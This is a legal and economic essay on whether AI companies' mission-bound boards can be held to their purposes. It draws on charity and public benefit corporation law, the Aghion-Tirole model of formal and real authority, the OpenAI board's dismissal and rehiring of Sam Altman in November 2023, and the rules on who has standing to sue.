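New York law required a judge to approve the sale of substantially all of a charity's assets. The board had to show that the terms were fair and reasonable and that the sale would promote the charity's purposes. After thirteen days of evidence, Fried refused approval on both grounds. The investment bank that told the board the hospital had no value as a business would earn its fee, 1% of the deal, only if a deal closed. The hospital group Continuum had offered to cover the hospital's losses for five years, on condition that the existing directors resign. Lenox Hill Hospital had offered to invest at least $3 million a year for ten years. The board had voted to sell before anyone studied whether the new clinics were needed or would work.

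Healio (2000) reports that Fried also found the clinics to be a "fundamentally different purpose" from the hospital's historic mission. The board was criticized for failing in its duty of obedience (Becker's ASC Review, *The Tax-Exempt Board Fiduciary Duties in the Context of Evaluating Strategic Alternatives*), though it had not enriched itself.

Two features of the hospital case help explain why the judge held the board to the hospital's purpose. The certificate described a particular kind of hospital, so the judge could see that a chain of clinics did not fit it. The board also had to persuade the judge before it could sell, whereas the Kirby siblings had to prove afterward that Fred had harmed the foundation. If the hospital's purpose had been to benefit humanity, Fried would have had much less basis for blocking the sale, because clinics for poor neighborhoods plainly do that.

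### Balancing under section 365

Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law requires the board of a public benefit corporation to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated public benefit. The law does not weight or rank these interests. Under its safe harbor, a balancing decision is treated as proper if the directors were informed and disinterested and the decision was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Directors owe no duty to members of the public merely because the company's purpose or conduct affects them, so those people cannot sue on that basis.

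Another provision helps protect directors from having to pay damages themselves. In deciding whether the company's charter shields a director from damages, a court does not treat a failure to balance as bad faith or disloyalty unless the director had a conflict of interest. A company can opt out of this rule in its charter.

*Drakes Landing* was the first case to test how these rules apply when control of a PBC changes hands. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, ran short of cash in early 2025. Two of its lenders offered $20 million on terms that would raise their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. The final price was $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in the previous funding round in 2021. The board appointed a committee of three independent directors to consider the offer, and the committee hired its own lawyers and financial advisers. Holders of more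 than half of the stock objected and asked for a vote, but the committee approved the deal without one. Some of the stockholders sued.

Cook dismissed the case in July 2026. The plaintiffs accepted that the committee was disinterested but complained that it had not searched hard enough for a better deal. Cook reasoned that this complaint concerned only the stockholders' money. To show that a PBC's directors were uninformed, a plaintiff must allege that they also failed to inform themselves about the people affected and the public benefit. Cook compared the condition about sound judgment to the test for corporate waste, which a decision fails only if the company gets literally nothing in return. The deal met that condition because MPower got cash it urgently needed.

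Cook left open whether a judge should apply enhanced scrutiny when a PBC changes hands, but thought these plaintiffs would almost certainly have lost under that test too. They were investors complaining about investors' losses, and none argued that the deal would hurt students, so the case is only indirect evidence of how a court would treat directors who neglected a public benefit. But such directors could rely on the same safe harbor, and a plaintiff would have the added difficulty of showing that the benefit had suffered.

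The ruling also bears on the comparison with Twitter that Stavros Gadinis made in an Associated Press story. Directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best price reasonably available. Cook held that PBC directors have no such duty. If Twitter had been a PBC, its directors could therefore have refused Musk and accepted less money from a buyer they thought more responsible.

Gadinis's claim that Twitter's actual directors had to accept Musk's offer is harder to assess. The duty to take the highest price applies to a board that has decided to sell, and an ordinary board can generally decline to sell if it honestly believes the company is worth more in the long run. Still, Gadinis describes an offer far above what the advisers thought Twitter was worth, so its directors would have struggled to find a financial reason to refuse, and their distrust of Musk would not have been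 enough.

### A delay that costs two billion dollars

Suppose a company has finished training a model, and waiting six months to release it would cost $2 billion in profit. The safety staff believe that waiting would lower the chance of an accident that does $400 billion of damage. Stockholders would bear $40 billion of that damage, and other people would bear the rest. The staff cannot measure the reduction well, and their estimates range from 0.1 to 2 percentage points.

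Waiting costs $2 billion and avoids between $0.4 billion (0.1% of $400 billion) and $8 billion of expected damage, depending on the estimate. It breaks even at 0.5 percentage points, which is within the range of estimates. The stockholders' own expected saving is between $40 million and $800 million, so they lose by waiting on every estimate.

| Holder | Must | May | May not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee whose votes elect the board | Learn about the decision and vote to serve the trust's purpose | Re-elect or replace the directors, whichever choice they make | Ignore the matter or vote for personal gain |
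| Director of a charity that built the model itself | Do what he or she honestly believes will advance the charitable purpose | Wait, or release the model and spend the money on the purpose | Release it to enrich insiders or investors |
| PBC director | Balance the $2 billion against the danger to other people and the stated public benefit | Wait or release | Look only at the money |
| Ordinary company director | Aim at long-term value for stockholders | Wait, if an accident could hurt the company more than the estimates suggest | Wait for other people's sake while expecting stockholders to lose |

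The trustee has the strictest duty but the least direct power, because the board decides when to release the model. The charity's director must treat the $2 billion as money for the purpose, and might reasonably think it would fund better safety research than a six-month delay would allow. A challenger in Delaware could argue that the director's choice to release was a "palpable and identifiable threat" to the charity's goals, but giving up a reduction in risk that might be 0.1 points or 2 points is unlikely to qualify.

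The PBC director is legally safe whether the company waits or releases, provided the director has read the estimates and considered what other people stand to lose. Neither choice is waste, because waiting gets the company a lower risk of an accident for its $2 billion and releasing lets it keep the money. OpenAI's PBC directors are an exception, since their agreement with California bars them from considering stockholders' financial interests in safety decisions.

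On these figures an ordinary director seems bound to release the model. But the director could reply that an accident would also bring new regulation and drive away staff and customers, and a court would be very unlikely to reject that judgment. Courts would therefore probably uphold either choice by any of the four, as long as the holder was careful and had no conflict of interest. The four differ most clearly in the reasons they can admit to. A PBC board could write in its minutes that it was waiting although stockholders would lose money, but an ordinary board that wrote this would give a plaintiff the best evidence in the case.

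### A personal stake or a seat on both boards

A conflict of interest can lead a court to review a decision much more closely. In *Oberly*, Fred Kirby and his brother sat on the boards of both the foundation and Alleghany. They abstained from Alleghany's vote on the swap but voted on it as directors of the foundation, and Walsh noted that their Alleghany seats could have given them a motive to favor that company. Their two sisters' only tie to Alleghany was stock, which the court also treated as a conflict. Since no neutral director was left to approve the swap, it had to pass the test of entire fairness. Under Gesell's rule in *Stern*, directors with ties to the other party must disclose them and abstain.

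The rules for PBC directors are looser. Under section 365, a director's stock in the company does not by itself create a conflict in a balancing decision unless it would in an ordinary company. Cook added that a director is not conflicted merely because a party to a deal chose them for the board.

These rules can treat the same director differently on two boards. Suppose a charity controls a PBC worth $500 billion, and a director of both owns $50 million of the PBC's stock. Both boards discuss the six-month delay. If the $2 billion loss lowers the share price by 0.4%, the delay costs this director $200,000. At the PBC's meeting, the director probably counts as disinterested and keeps the safe harbor. At the charity's meeting, the court's treatment of the Kirby sisters suggests that the same shares are a conflict, at least if the charity is giving something up for the company's benefit. This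 matters in practice for OpenAI, whose Foundation shares directors with the company it controls.

Fairness review is also better at protecting a charity's assets than its purpose. In *Oberly* the court could compare the price of the shares with what other buyers would have paid. A decision to delay a model has no price or competing bids to compare. A judge could find out who voted and what they disclosed, but would have no similar way to test whether the decision was fair to humanity.

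### Wide discretion and its critics

Experts quoted by the Associated Press say that Anthropic's arrangements leave it wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. The legal rules support a harsher criticism. If directors can defend almost any balance, and usually pay nothing even if they fail to balance at all, section 365 may grant a permission rather than impose a duty. Cook thought a plaintiff might conceivably show bad faith by proving that directors "utterly failed to attempt to" balance, but observed that section 365 appears to rule this out when the directors have no conflict of interest.

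The argument for wide discretion is that judges would make worse decisions. In the example, a judge would have to decide whether waiting six months lowered the risk by more or less than 0.5 percentage points, a question the company's own specialists could not answer. The judge would also know the outcome, so the high estimate would look obvious after an accident and the low one after an uneventful release. The threat of lawsuits would distract directors from the purpose. If they had to pay for accidents but not for delays, they would delay too often, and if they had to pay only for lost profits, they would release too soon.

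This is a convincing reason for judges not to decide when to release a model, but a weaker reason for them to give up other kinds of review. Gesell needed no investment expertise to see that a committee had not met for eleven years. Fried rejected a professional valuation of a hospital because other hospitals' offers contradicted it. Judges can assess a decision when they have something definite to compare it with, such as a meeting schedule, a rival bid or a specific purpose.

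Founders can supply some of that themselves. Delaware allows a PBC to provide in its certificate that a failure to balance counts as bad faith, which would expose directors to damages. By default, a PBC owes its report on the public benefit only to its stockholders and only every two years. The certificate or bylaws may also require the company to publish that report and to measure its progress by an outside standard. Without such terms, the second premise holds in a weak form, because the law requires the holders of control to be honest, to pay attention and not to give up the purpose for their own gain, but does not require them to serve the purpose well.

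## When legal control cannot be used: OpenAI's board in November 2023

Directors can meet every legally enforceable duty and still be unable to carry out a decision. On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. The board had the legal right to do so, but within five days it rehired him and most of its members gave up their seats. The argument's third premise is that those who hold control can use it in practice, and these events are the best evidence of whether that is true at an AI company.

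### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) uses a model to explain how someone with the right to decide can lose control of the decisions. It uses the terms formal and real authority for what amounts to legal and effective control.

In the model, a superior, such as a board, and a subordinate, such as a chief executive, choose among several projects that look alike until investigated. Each would do very badly under at least one project, so neither wants to pick blindly. Both put effort into finding out what the projects would bring. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e.

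If the superior is informed, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate recommends. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his own favorite and she approves it, because on average it still serves her better than doing nothing. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead. The subordinate therefore decides when only he is informed, which happens with probability (1 − E) × e.

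Suppose a board meets a few times a year and learns enough to make 20% of decisions (E = 0.2), while its full-time chief executive learns enough to make 90% of them (e = 0.9). The chief executive decides whenever the board doesn't know enough and the chief executive does, which is (1 − 0.2) × 0.9 = 72% of the time. The board makes only 20% of the decisions, although it could lawfully make all of them.

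The board could investigate more, but a subordinate who expects his superior to overrule him has less reason to look for good projects, so e tends to fall as E rises. The last row of this table assumes that e halves.

| E (board) | e (chief executive) | Board decides | Chief executive decides | Nothing goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 20% | 72% | 8% |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 60% | 36% | 4% |
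| 0.6 | 0.45 | 60% | 18% | 22% |

Whether closer oversight benefits the board depends on how closely its aims match the chief executive's. If the board gets half of its ideal benefit from a project that the chief executive picks, raising E from 0.2 to 0.6 while e halves increases its average benefit from 56% to 69% of the ideal. If it gets 90%, the same change lowers its average from about 85% to 76%. A board can sensibly leave a chief executive alone while their aims agree, but founders set up a purpose-bound board for cases when those aims differ.

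Aghion and Tirole also show when a subordinate gains by keeping his superior uninformed. If she learns enough to decide for herself, he gets a fraction β of his ideal benefit from the project she chooses, but gives up e, his chance of getting his own favorite. He gains from sharing what he knows only if β is larger than e. A chief executive who has a 90% chance of getting his favorite project, and would get 30% of his ideal benefit from the board's choice, does better if the board knows less.

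In the basic model, an informed superior always gets her way, because Aghion and Tirole assume that her choice never leaves the subordinate badly enough off to quit. The model can allow for resignations by adding q, the probability that a decision survives the reaction of the people who have to carry it out. For decisions that staff and funders oppose, the board then gets its way with probability E × q, where E is the probability that the board is informed. If E is 0.6 and q is 0.1, that probability is 6%, even though the board's legal rights have not changed.

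### November 17 to 22

The charity OpenAI, Inc. governed all of OpenAI's activities, and investors had no vote on who sat on its board. Three of the six board members worked for the company: Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The independent directors, who held no equity, were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

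On Friday, November 17, the other four directors removed Altman and Brockman from the board and dismissed Altman as chief executive. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work. The directors gave no examples. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and expected Brockman to stay on as president, but he quit.

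Over the weekend, OpenAI's remaining executives urged the directors to resign in favor of a new board. Late on Sunday the directors instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, hired Altman to lead its AI research division, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Microsoft hired the ex CEO of OpenAI* (2023).

On Monday the staff circulated an open letter to the board, calling the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and warning that the signatories might leave for Microsoft, which had assured them of jobs, unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman (InformationWeek, *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*). Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reported that about 500 employees signed at first and more than 700 had signed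 by the afternoon. By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever also signed, which left three directors holding out.

The signatories also alleged that the directors had told executives that OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with its mission, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). The purpose clause allows that reading, because it does not require OpenAI to do the work itself. But the staff would have continued the work at Microsoft, an ordinary company with no legal duty to OpenAI's mission. The directors' threat to hold out was weak because letting the company collapse would have ended what influence they had over the people building the technology.

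On November 21 the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, Bret Taylor, a technology executive, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a member. Microsoft got a nonvoting observer seat, which it later gave up under antitrust scrutiny. OpenAI published a message to staff in which Altman wrote that the company had not lost a single employee or customer.

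Nobody overrode the board's legal rights. The directors used the same powers to rehire Altman that they had used to dismiss him, and those powers still helped them bargain. The staff had demanded that every director resign, but D'Angelo kept his seat. Altman and Brockman did not immediately return to the board, and Taylor promised an independent review.

### What the directors knew

In a May 2024 interview, Toner publicly explained the dismissal. As Fortune (2024) reported, she said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied outright. The directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. According to *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*, a commentary on the interview, she also said that Altman had several times given the board false information about the company's safety processes and that, after she published a research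 paper, he had lied to other directors to push her off the board.

Former directors and executives gave more evidence under oath in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's shift toward a for-profit model, which the jury rejected. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk*). He had gathered evidence for months (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). Murati testified that Altman had once wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, and that she did not think he was telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

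Altman told the jury that he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson. Murati and Sutskever had firsthand reasons to distrust him, but they ended up supporting him as chief executive because they feared the company would otherwise collapse. Murati testified that she had wanted him to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification for removing him. She said OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Sutskever said he signed the staff letter to keep the company from collapsing.

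An outside review by the law firm WilmerHale, which the new board had hired, had reached a narrower conclusion in 2024. WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published, it found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion and stated its reasons accurately. It also found that the directors had rushed, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond to their concerns, and had not expected to destabilize the company. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust rather than to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or finances, and concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

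That conclusion is weak evidence about whether the dismissal was wise, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it distrusts even when nothing compels it to. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had also joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back. The finding about product safety is harder to discount, but it is less reassuring than it looks because, on Toner's account, some of the misinformation concerned safety processes. A board that cannot believe its chief executive's statements about safety cannot supervise it, even if the board has no complaint about any particular product.

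### Competing explanations

Some scholars took the reversal as proof that the structure had failed. Tallarita's *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023) drew five lessons from it. According to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), he argued that a company serious about its social purpose must constrain both investors and executives, and that even a creative structure will struggle to contain the profit motive. This view is supported by the fact that OpenAI's investors had no votes and still got the outcome they wanted, so reallocating votes would not have helped the board.

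Others blame the directors. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he repeatedly asked them what had happened and never received a meaningful explanation, according to Republic World's *'Amateur City'*, which is titled after his description of their conduct. IMD's *OpenAI the future is looking great for AI less so for humanity*, a commentary from a Swiss business school, argues that the board hurt its own cause, because people worried about AI safety would now struggle to get a hearing. Nadella had $13 billion of Microsoft's money to protect, and the IMD commentary assumed that the directors wanted to slow AI development, which WilmerHale's later finding contradicted. But the complaint about the directors' silence is justified. Sutskever had collected months of evidence, and the board gave the public a single phrase. The directors could at least have shown the evidence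 to their own choice of interim chief executive before they announced her appointment.

Secrecy did have a purpose. A warning would have given Altman time to rally staff and investors, and publishing accusations against him could have brought a lawsuit. The commentary on Toner's interview also defends the dismissal itself, arguing that if Altman lied to directors in order to change the board's membership, the board had to act. The model supports this argument, since a board that depends on an unreliable chief executive for its information has a low E on every later decision. A chief executive who also picks the directors will have no reason to worry when E rises.

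These explanations are compatible. The sworn testimony supports the directors' complaint, although Altman disputes it, and the directors handled the dismissal badly. Their mistakes explain why they lost so quickly but don't fully explain why they had nobody to turn to. When an ordinary company's board mishandles a dismissal, it can ask the large stockholders who elected it for support. OpenAI's board was responsible for a purpose and had no such stockholders to ask, while the investors, the senior executives and nearly all the staff wanted Altman back.

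A better-prepared board might have won. But a safeguard is poor for the cases that matter most if it works only when part-time directors make no serious mistakes against a better-informed chief executive. At OpenAI in 2023, the third premise held only for decisions that the staff and Microsoft would tolerate.

### Amoral drift

Economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to abandon social commitments under market pressure. In their explanation, this can happen even if stockholders are not greedy. Suppose the flour mill were a public company, and a bidder offered $10 a share above the market price, planning to save money by polluting the river. One stockholder would give up $50 to keep the river clean. But if her sale has only a one in a thousand chance of deciding the outcome, refusing to sell is worth just 5 cents to her. She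 sells, and so do others like her. The mill's directors foresee this and start polluting first, so that no bidder can profit by replacing them.

Hart and Zingales suggest protective charter terms, shares with unequal votes and boards like those of charitable foundations, all of which take power away from stockholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic did the same and so guarded against the wrong people, because the danger comes from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who hold a stake in future profits and also provide something the company cannot replace. A stockholder who dislikes a decision can sell, but an engineer can leave with essential knowledge and a supplier can cut off access to computers.

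Both pressures were strong at OpenAI. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion since 2019, much of it reportedly as credits for its cloud computing service. Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its access to servers. The staff also had a lot of money at stake. After Altman's dismissal, outside investors began pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considered valuing OpenAI's equity at nothing. In February 2024, staff could sell shares to the investment firm Thrive Capital at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

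Paying employees in shares also changes how much risk they want. Someone on a salary loses her job if a gamble fails and gains little if it succeeds, so she has reason to prefer caution, while someone with a large shareholding gains enormously from success. A young company often has little except shares to offer, so it tends to create superstakeholders as it hires.

The chapter acknowledges that its explanation of the staff revolt is speculative, and the evidence does not single out money as the cause. The signatories complained about the board's competence and its care for the mission. Sutskever had helped to dismiss Altman and still signed. Something like a bank run could explain the revolt. An employee who expects most colleagues to leave has good reason to sign, even if she thinks the board was right, because she doesn't want to stay at an empty company. Microsoft's offer made the run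 more likely by removing the risk of unemployment. If so, even staff with no shares might have revolted, and changing how staff were paid would have helped less than the chapter implies.

"Drift" is also a poor description of what happened in November 2023. WilmerHale found no dispute over finances or the pace of development, so the board was not defending safety against a specific profitable plan. The episode shows that staff and a major supplier could veto the board's choice of chief executive. It does not show whether they would also use that power to push the company toward profit.

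According to Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026), Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School worry about the opposite problem, that unelected directors can override stockholders in pursuit of a social mission. They compare the AI companies to Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream brand formerly owned by Unilever. A board strong enough to resist investors may also misuse its strength, but the warning fits OpenAI's board in 2023 poorly, since those directors could not even replace a chief executive.

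The law review chapter considers several ways to weaken the pressure. A company could grant employees more shares if it meets safety goals and fewer if accidents occur. But safety is hard to measure, and a board that had already drifted from the mission would judge it badly. An outside body such as Anthropic's trust might judge it better. A typical grant also pays out after three years, while some dangers may take decades to appear. The company could also borrow from lenders who accept low returns for the sake of the mission, and pay staff and suppliers in cash instead of shares. Under one proposal, the loan would convert into shares if the company abandoned its mission, diluting the other owners. However, few investors would lend billions of dollars on such terms. OpenAI gave a similar reason for restructuring, saying that donations and capped returns could not cover its costs.

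Tallarita concludes that better company design can help only temporarily and that governments must deal with catastrophic risks. His argument is persuasive for risks that one company's restraint cannot remove, but he does not settle how a board should keep its authority in the meantime.

### Information and successors

Another weakness has less to do with money. Directors learn most of what they know from the managers they supervise. If Toner's account is right, Altman behaved as the model predicts for a chief executive whose aims differ from the board's. A legal right to information doesn't solve this, because directors have to know something exists before they can ask for it. They can raise E without relying on the chief executive by hiring their own technical staff, meeting employees privately and receiving reports directly from the safety team. After the review, OpenAI's board created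 an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors. That may help, but a hotline works only if employees want the board to know, and in November 2023 almost all of them sided with the chief executive.

Directors who choose their own successors are also vulnerable. The practice is meant to protect the purpose, since investors cannot vote in directors who will abandon it, and directors who care about it can choose others who share their commitment. But it also leaves them without outside voters to defend them or restore the board after a defeat, so a brief crisis can have permanent effects. Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, the three directors after the settlement, held the same legal powers as the board that had dismissed Altman. In March 2024 their board elected three new members, and Altman rejoined it.

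## Who can take trustees and directors to court

The dispute over OpenAI's board in November 2023 ended in a settlement, so no judge had to decide whether anyone had breached a duty. The argument's fourth premise is that someone can and will enforce the duties of those who hold control. Doing so in court requires standing, the right to bring a particular claim.

The beneficiaries of an ordinary private trust can sue its trustees. A charity usually serves an open-ended group, such as the sick people of a city, and no member of that group owns a definite share of the benefit. The law therefore gives the right to sue to a public official and a few other people. Who can sue depends on the state and on whether the defendant runs a charity, a company or a purpose trust.

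### The attorney general

State attorneys general have the main responsibility for overseeing charities. *Charitable Oversight* (Atkins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025), written by a group of charity regulators, explains that an attorney general can investigate misused funds, self-dealing and other breaches of duty, and is often the only person who can sue over them. OpenAI answers to the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Both used that authority in 2025 to set conditions on the company's recapitalization.

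Few states have the staff for a long case against a large organization. Lott, Boris and colleagues (2016), in *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector*, surveyed the offices that oversee charities in 2013 and 2014 and counted about 355 lawyers and other staff across 48 states and other jurisdictions. Fifteen of the 48 had less than one full-time post, more than half had fewer than three, and nine had ten or more. Fundraising abuses were the most common area of enforcement, named by 62% of the offices, while 36% named governance.

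Those figures are more than a decade old, but state oversight has probably not improved. Atkins and colleagues write that state resources "largely remain static", although the IRS granted tax-exempt status to more than 300,000 new charities from 2020 through 2023. The IRS examines fewer than 1% of exempt organizations each year.

A state can hire outside help for a prominent case. Delaware's attorney general brought in a Manhattan law firm and the financial advisers Moelis & Co. to support the official negotiating with OpenAI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*. Her spokesperson said the state does not often intervene in this way, and such cases usually concern nonprofit hospitals. A less visible departure from the founding purpose, such as a safety committee that stops asking hard questions, might never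 come to the office's attention.

Attorneys general may also have reasons to be lenient with an important local company. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. California still sued OpenAI in November 2026, but for public nuisance and unfair business practices rather than for departing from a charitable purpose.

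An attorney general has no comparable authority over Anthropic, because neither a PBC nor a noncharitable purpose trust is a charity. A state can sue Anthropic under laws that apply to every business, but it cannot ask a court to hold the trustees to their purpose, as it could with a charity's directors.

### Fellow trustees and directors

An attorney general may also investigate a dispute and apply the wrong test, as happened in the Supreme Court of California's *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964). The college was a charity that had trained osteopaths since 1914. Osteopaths are physicians whose education emphasizes the muscles and skeleton and treatment by hand. In 1961 most of the trustees voted to drop "osteopathic" from the college's name and seek accreditation as an ordinary medical school. Three trustees sued the other 23 to stop them.

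The attorney general had reviewed the plan and concluded that it "would not be detrimental to the public interest". He also refused to give the three trustees relator status, which lets a private person sue with the attorney general's permission. The trial court dismissed the case, partly because it thought the three had no right to bring it.

The state's highest court disagreed. Roger Traynor, writing for the majority, called the attorney general's test "clearly incorrect" because a charity may use its assets only for the purposes for which it received them. An ordinary medical school may serve the public well and still not be the school that donors to an osteopathic college paid for. If an official applies the attorney general's test to a company like OpenAI, a restructuring could pass because it seems good for the state, regardless of its effect on the founding purpose.

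Traynor gave practical reasons for letting trustees sue. Trustees are in the best position to learn about a breach, while an attorney general may never hear of it or may be too busy to act. Trustees are also few in number and already have a duty to manage the charity, so the usual worry about harassing lawsuits hardly applies. The attorney general would still have to be a party and could speak for the public. The same rule covers directors of a charitable corporation, even though the corporation, not the directors, holds legal title to the assets.

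Marshall McComb dissented. He argued that the legislature had authorized only the attorney general to correct a charity's departures from its purpose, and that the majority had overturned a 1954 decision on which people had relied for ten years. The majority held that the three trustees could try to prove that the college had abandoned its purpose, but did not decide whether it had.

Under *Holt*, a dissenting director of the OpenAI Foundation has a good argument for standing in California, but only while in office. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their clearest basis for suing their former colleagues when they gave up their seats in the 2023 settlement. A board that chooses its own members can also avoid choosing people who might sue.

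### Donors and their heirs

In most states, people who give money to a charity for a particular purpose have traditionally had no right to sue if the charity spends it on something else. The Carl J. Herzog Foundation gave the University of Bridgeport $250,000 in 1987 and 1988 for scholarships for disadvantaged students in medical fields. The university used the money for nursing students, but closed its nursing school in 1991. The foundation alleged that the money had then gone into the university's general funds. It asked a court to make the university separate the money and account for it, and either restore the scholarships or pass the money to another charity.

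In *Carl J. Herzog Foundation, Inc. v. University of Bridgeport* (1997), the Connecticut Supreme Court held that the foundation lacked standing to sue. The foundation relied on a state law that lets a university drop a donor's restriction if the donor agrees in writing. An appeals court had thought it odd to require a donor's consent but refuse the donor a hearing when the university did not seek that consent. The Supreme Court held that the law had not changed the older rule, under which a donor who has completed a gift cannot sue to enforce its terms unless the donor expressly kept the right to sue. Only the attorney general could enforce the restriction.

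The people who drafted the model for the Connecticut law had a tax reason for not giving donors the right to sue. Donors can deduct a gift from taxable income only if they give up control of the money, so those who kept some power over it might lose the deduction. The court added that the drafters had wanted to make outdated restrictions easier to remove, and that letting donors sue would have defeated that purpose. It also quoted a 1979 Delaware decision that the attorney general has "the exclusive power" to enforce charitable trusts there, which suggests that OpenAI's donors would have difficulty suing in Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated.

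A New York court took a different view four years later. In 1971, R. Brinkley Smithers promised $10 million to St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital for an alcoholism treatment center outside the hospital's wards. His letter reserved the right to approve detailed plans and staff appointments. In 1995, a year after he died, the hospital announced that it would sell the center's building and move the program into a hospital ward. It then admitted that it had been moving money from the center's endowment into its general funds since before his death.

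His widow, Adele Smithers, went to the attorney general, and the hospital put back nearly $5 million, but not the income the money would have earned in the meantime, according to Casebriefsco's *Smithers v. St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center*. The attorney general also decided that the terms of the gift allowed the hospital to sell the building, and settled. She sued on behalf of her husband's estate, and both the hospital and the attorney general asked the court to dismiss her case.

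In *Smithers v. St. Luke's Hosp* (2001), New York's Appellate Division held, with one dissent, that Smithers's estate had standing "in the circumstances here present", a qualification that makes the decision cautious. The estate has this right alongside the attorney general, according to LexPlug's *Smithers v. St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center Case Brief*. Smithers had kept a say in how the hospital ran the center, so his gift came closer than the Herzog gift to the reserved control that Connecticut required.

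A founder can avoid much of this uncertainty by writing the right to sue into the gift. If the flour mill's founder had given her voting share to a charity, she could have kept a right to take it back if the charity closed the mill, and she could have arranged for someone to use that right after her death. She might have lost a tax deduction by doing so.

### People with a special interest

Courts sometimes allow a lawsuit by a person with a particular connection to a charity. In *Hardman v. Feinstein* (1987), the California Court of Appeal limited this to people with a "special and definite interest" in the charitable trust, such as a trustee. Loyalty to an institution may not be enough. Two Yale alumni sued to enforce the university's charter, and a Connecticut trial court ruled that they lacked standing because the charter was not a contract made for their benefit. The alumni appealed,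 according to Steinmetz's *Contract Law Appellate Court Opinion*.

The special-interest rule works poorly when the founding purpose is broad. A hospital has identifiable patients, such as those who sued Sibley Memorial's directors in the 1970s. If an AI company's purpose is to benefit all of humanity, everyone has an interest in it, so nobody's interest is special. Someone injured by a chatbot can sue over the injury, but that is not a claim to enforce the company's mission.

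### Stockholders of a public benefit corporation

Members of the public cannot sue a public benefit corporation's directors for failing to balance the interests the law requires them to consider, but stockholders can if they own enough stock. Section 367 of the Delaware Code requires the plaintiffs to own together at least 2% of the company's shares on the day they sue. If the company's shares trade on a national exchange, the plaintiffs need either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

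In a company worth $100 million, 2% of the shares is worth $2 million. In a larger company, listing the shares makes a big difference.

| Company's value | Stake needed if unlisted | Stake needed if listed | Listed stake as part of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $1 million | $1 million | 2% |
| $100 million | $2 million | $2 million | 2% |
| $10 billion | $200 million | $2 million | 0.02% |
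| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $2 million | 0.0002% |

In an unlisted company worth a trillion dollars, only a few of the biggest investors could sue, unless smaller holders pooled $20 billion of stock. The biggest investors usually have the strongest financial reasons to want less restraint. Once the company lists its shares, plaintiffs need only $2 million of stock, or one dollar in every 500,000 of its value. A hundred employees with $20,000 of stock each could qualify together. A campaign group could buy $2 million of shares, sue, and later sell them, and to qualify it would risk only a fall in the share price in the meantime. Anthropic's stockholders have been in this position since its shares began trading in November 2026.

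However, buying shares after a bad decision may be too late. Many such suits are derivative, meaning that a stockholder sues on the company's behalf, and in Delaware a derivative plaintiff generally must have owned stock when the disputed decision was made. Until 2020, section 367 mentioned only derivative suits, as the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) shows. The current version also applies the threshold to suits that stockholders bring in their own names, so they cannot avoid it by suing directly.

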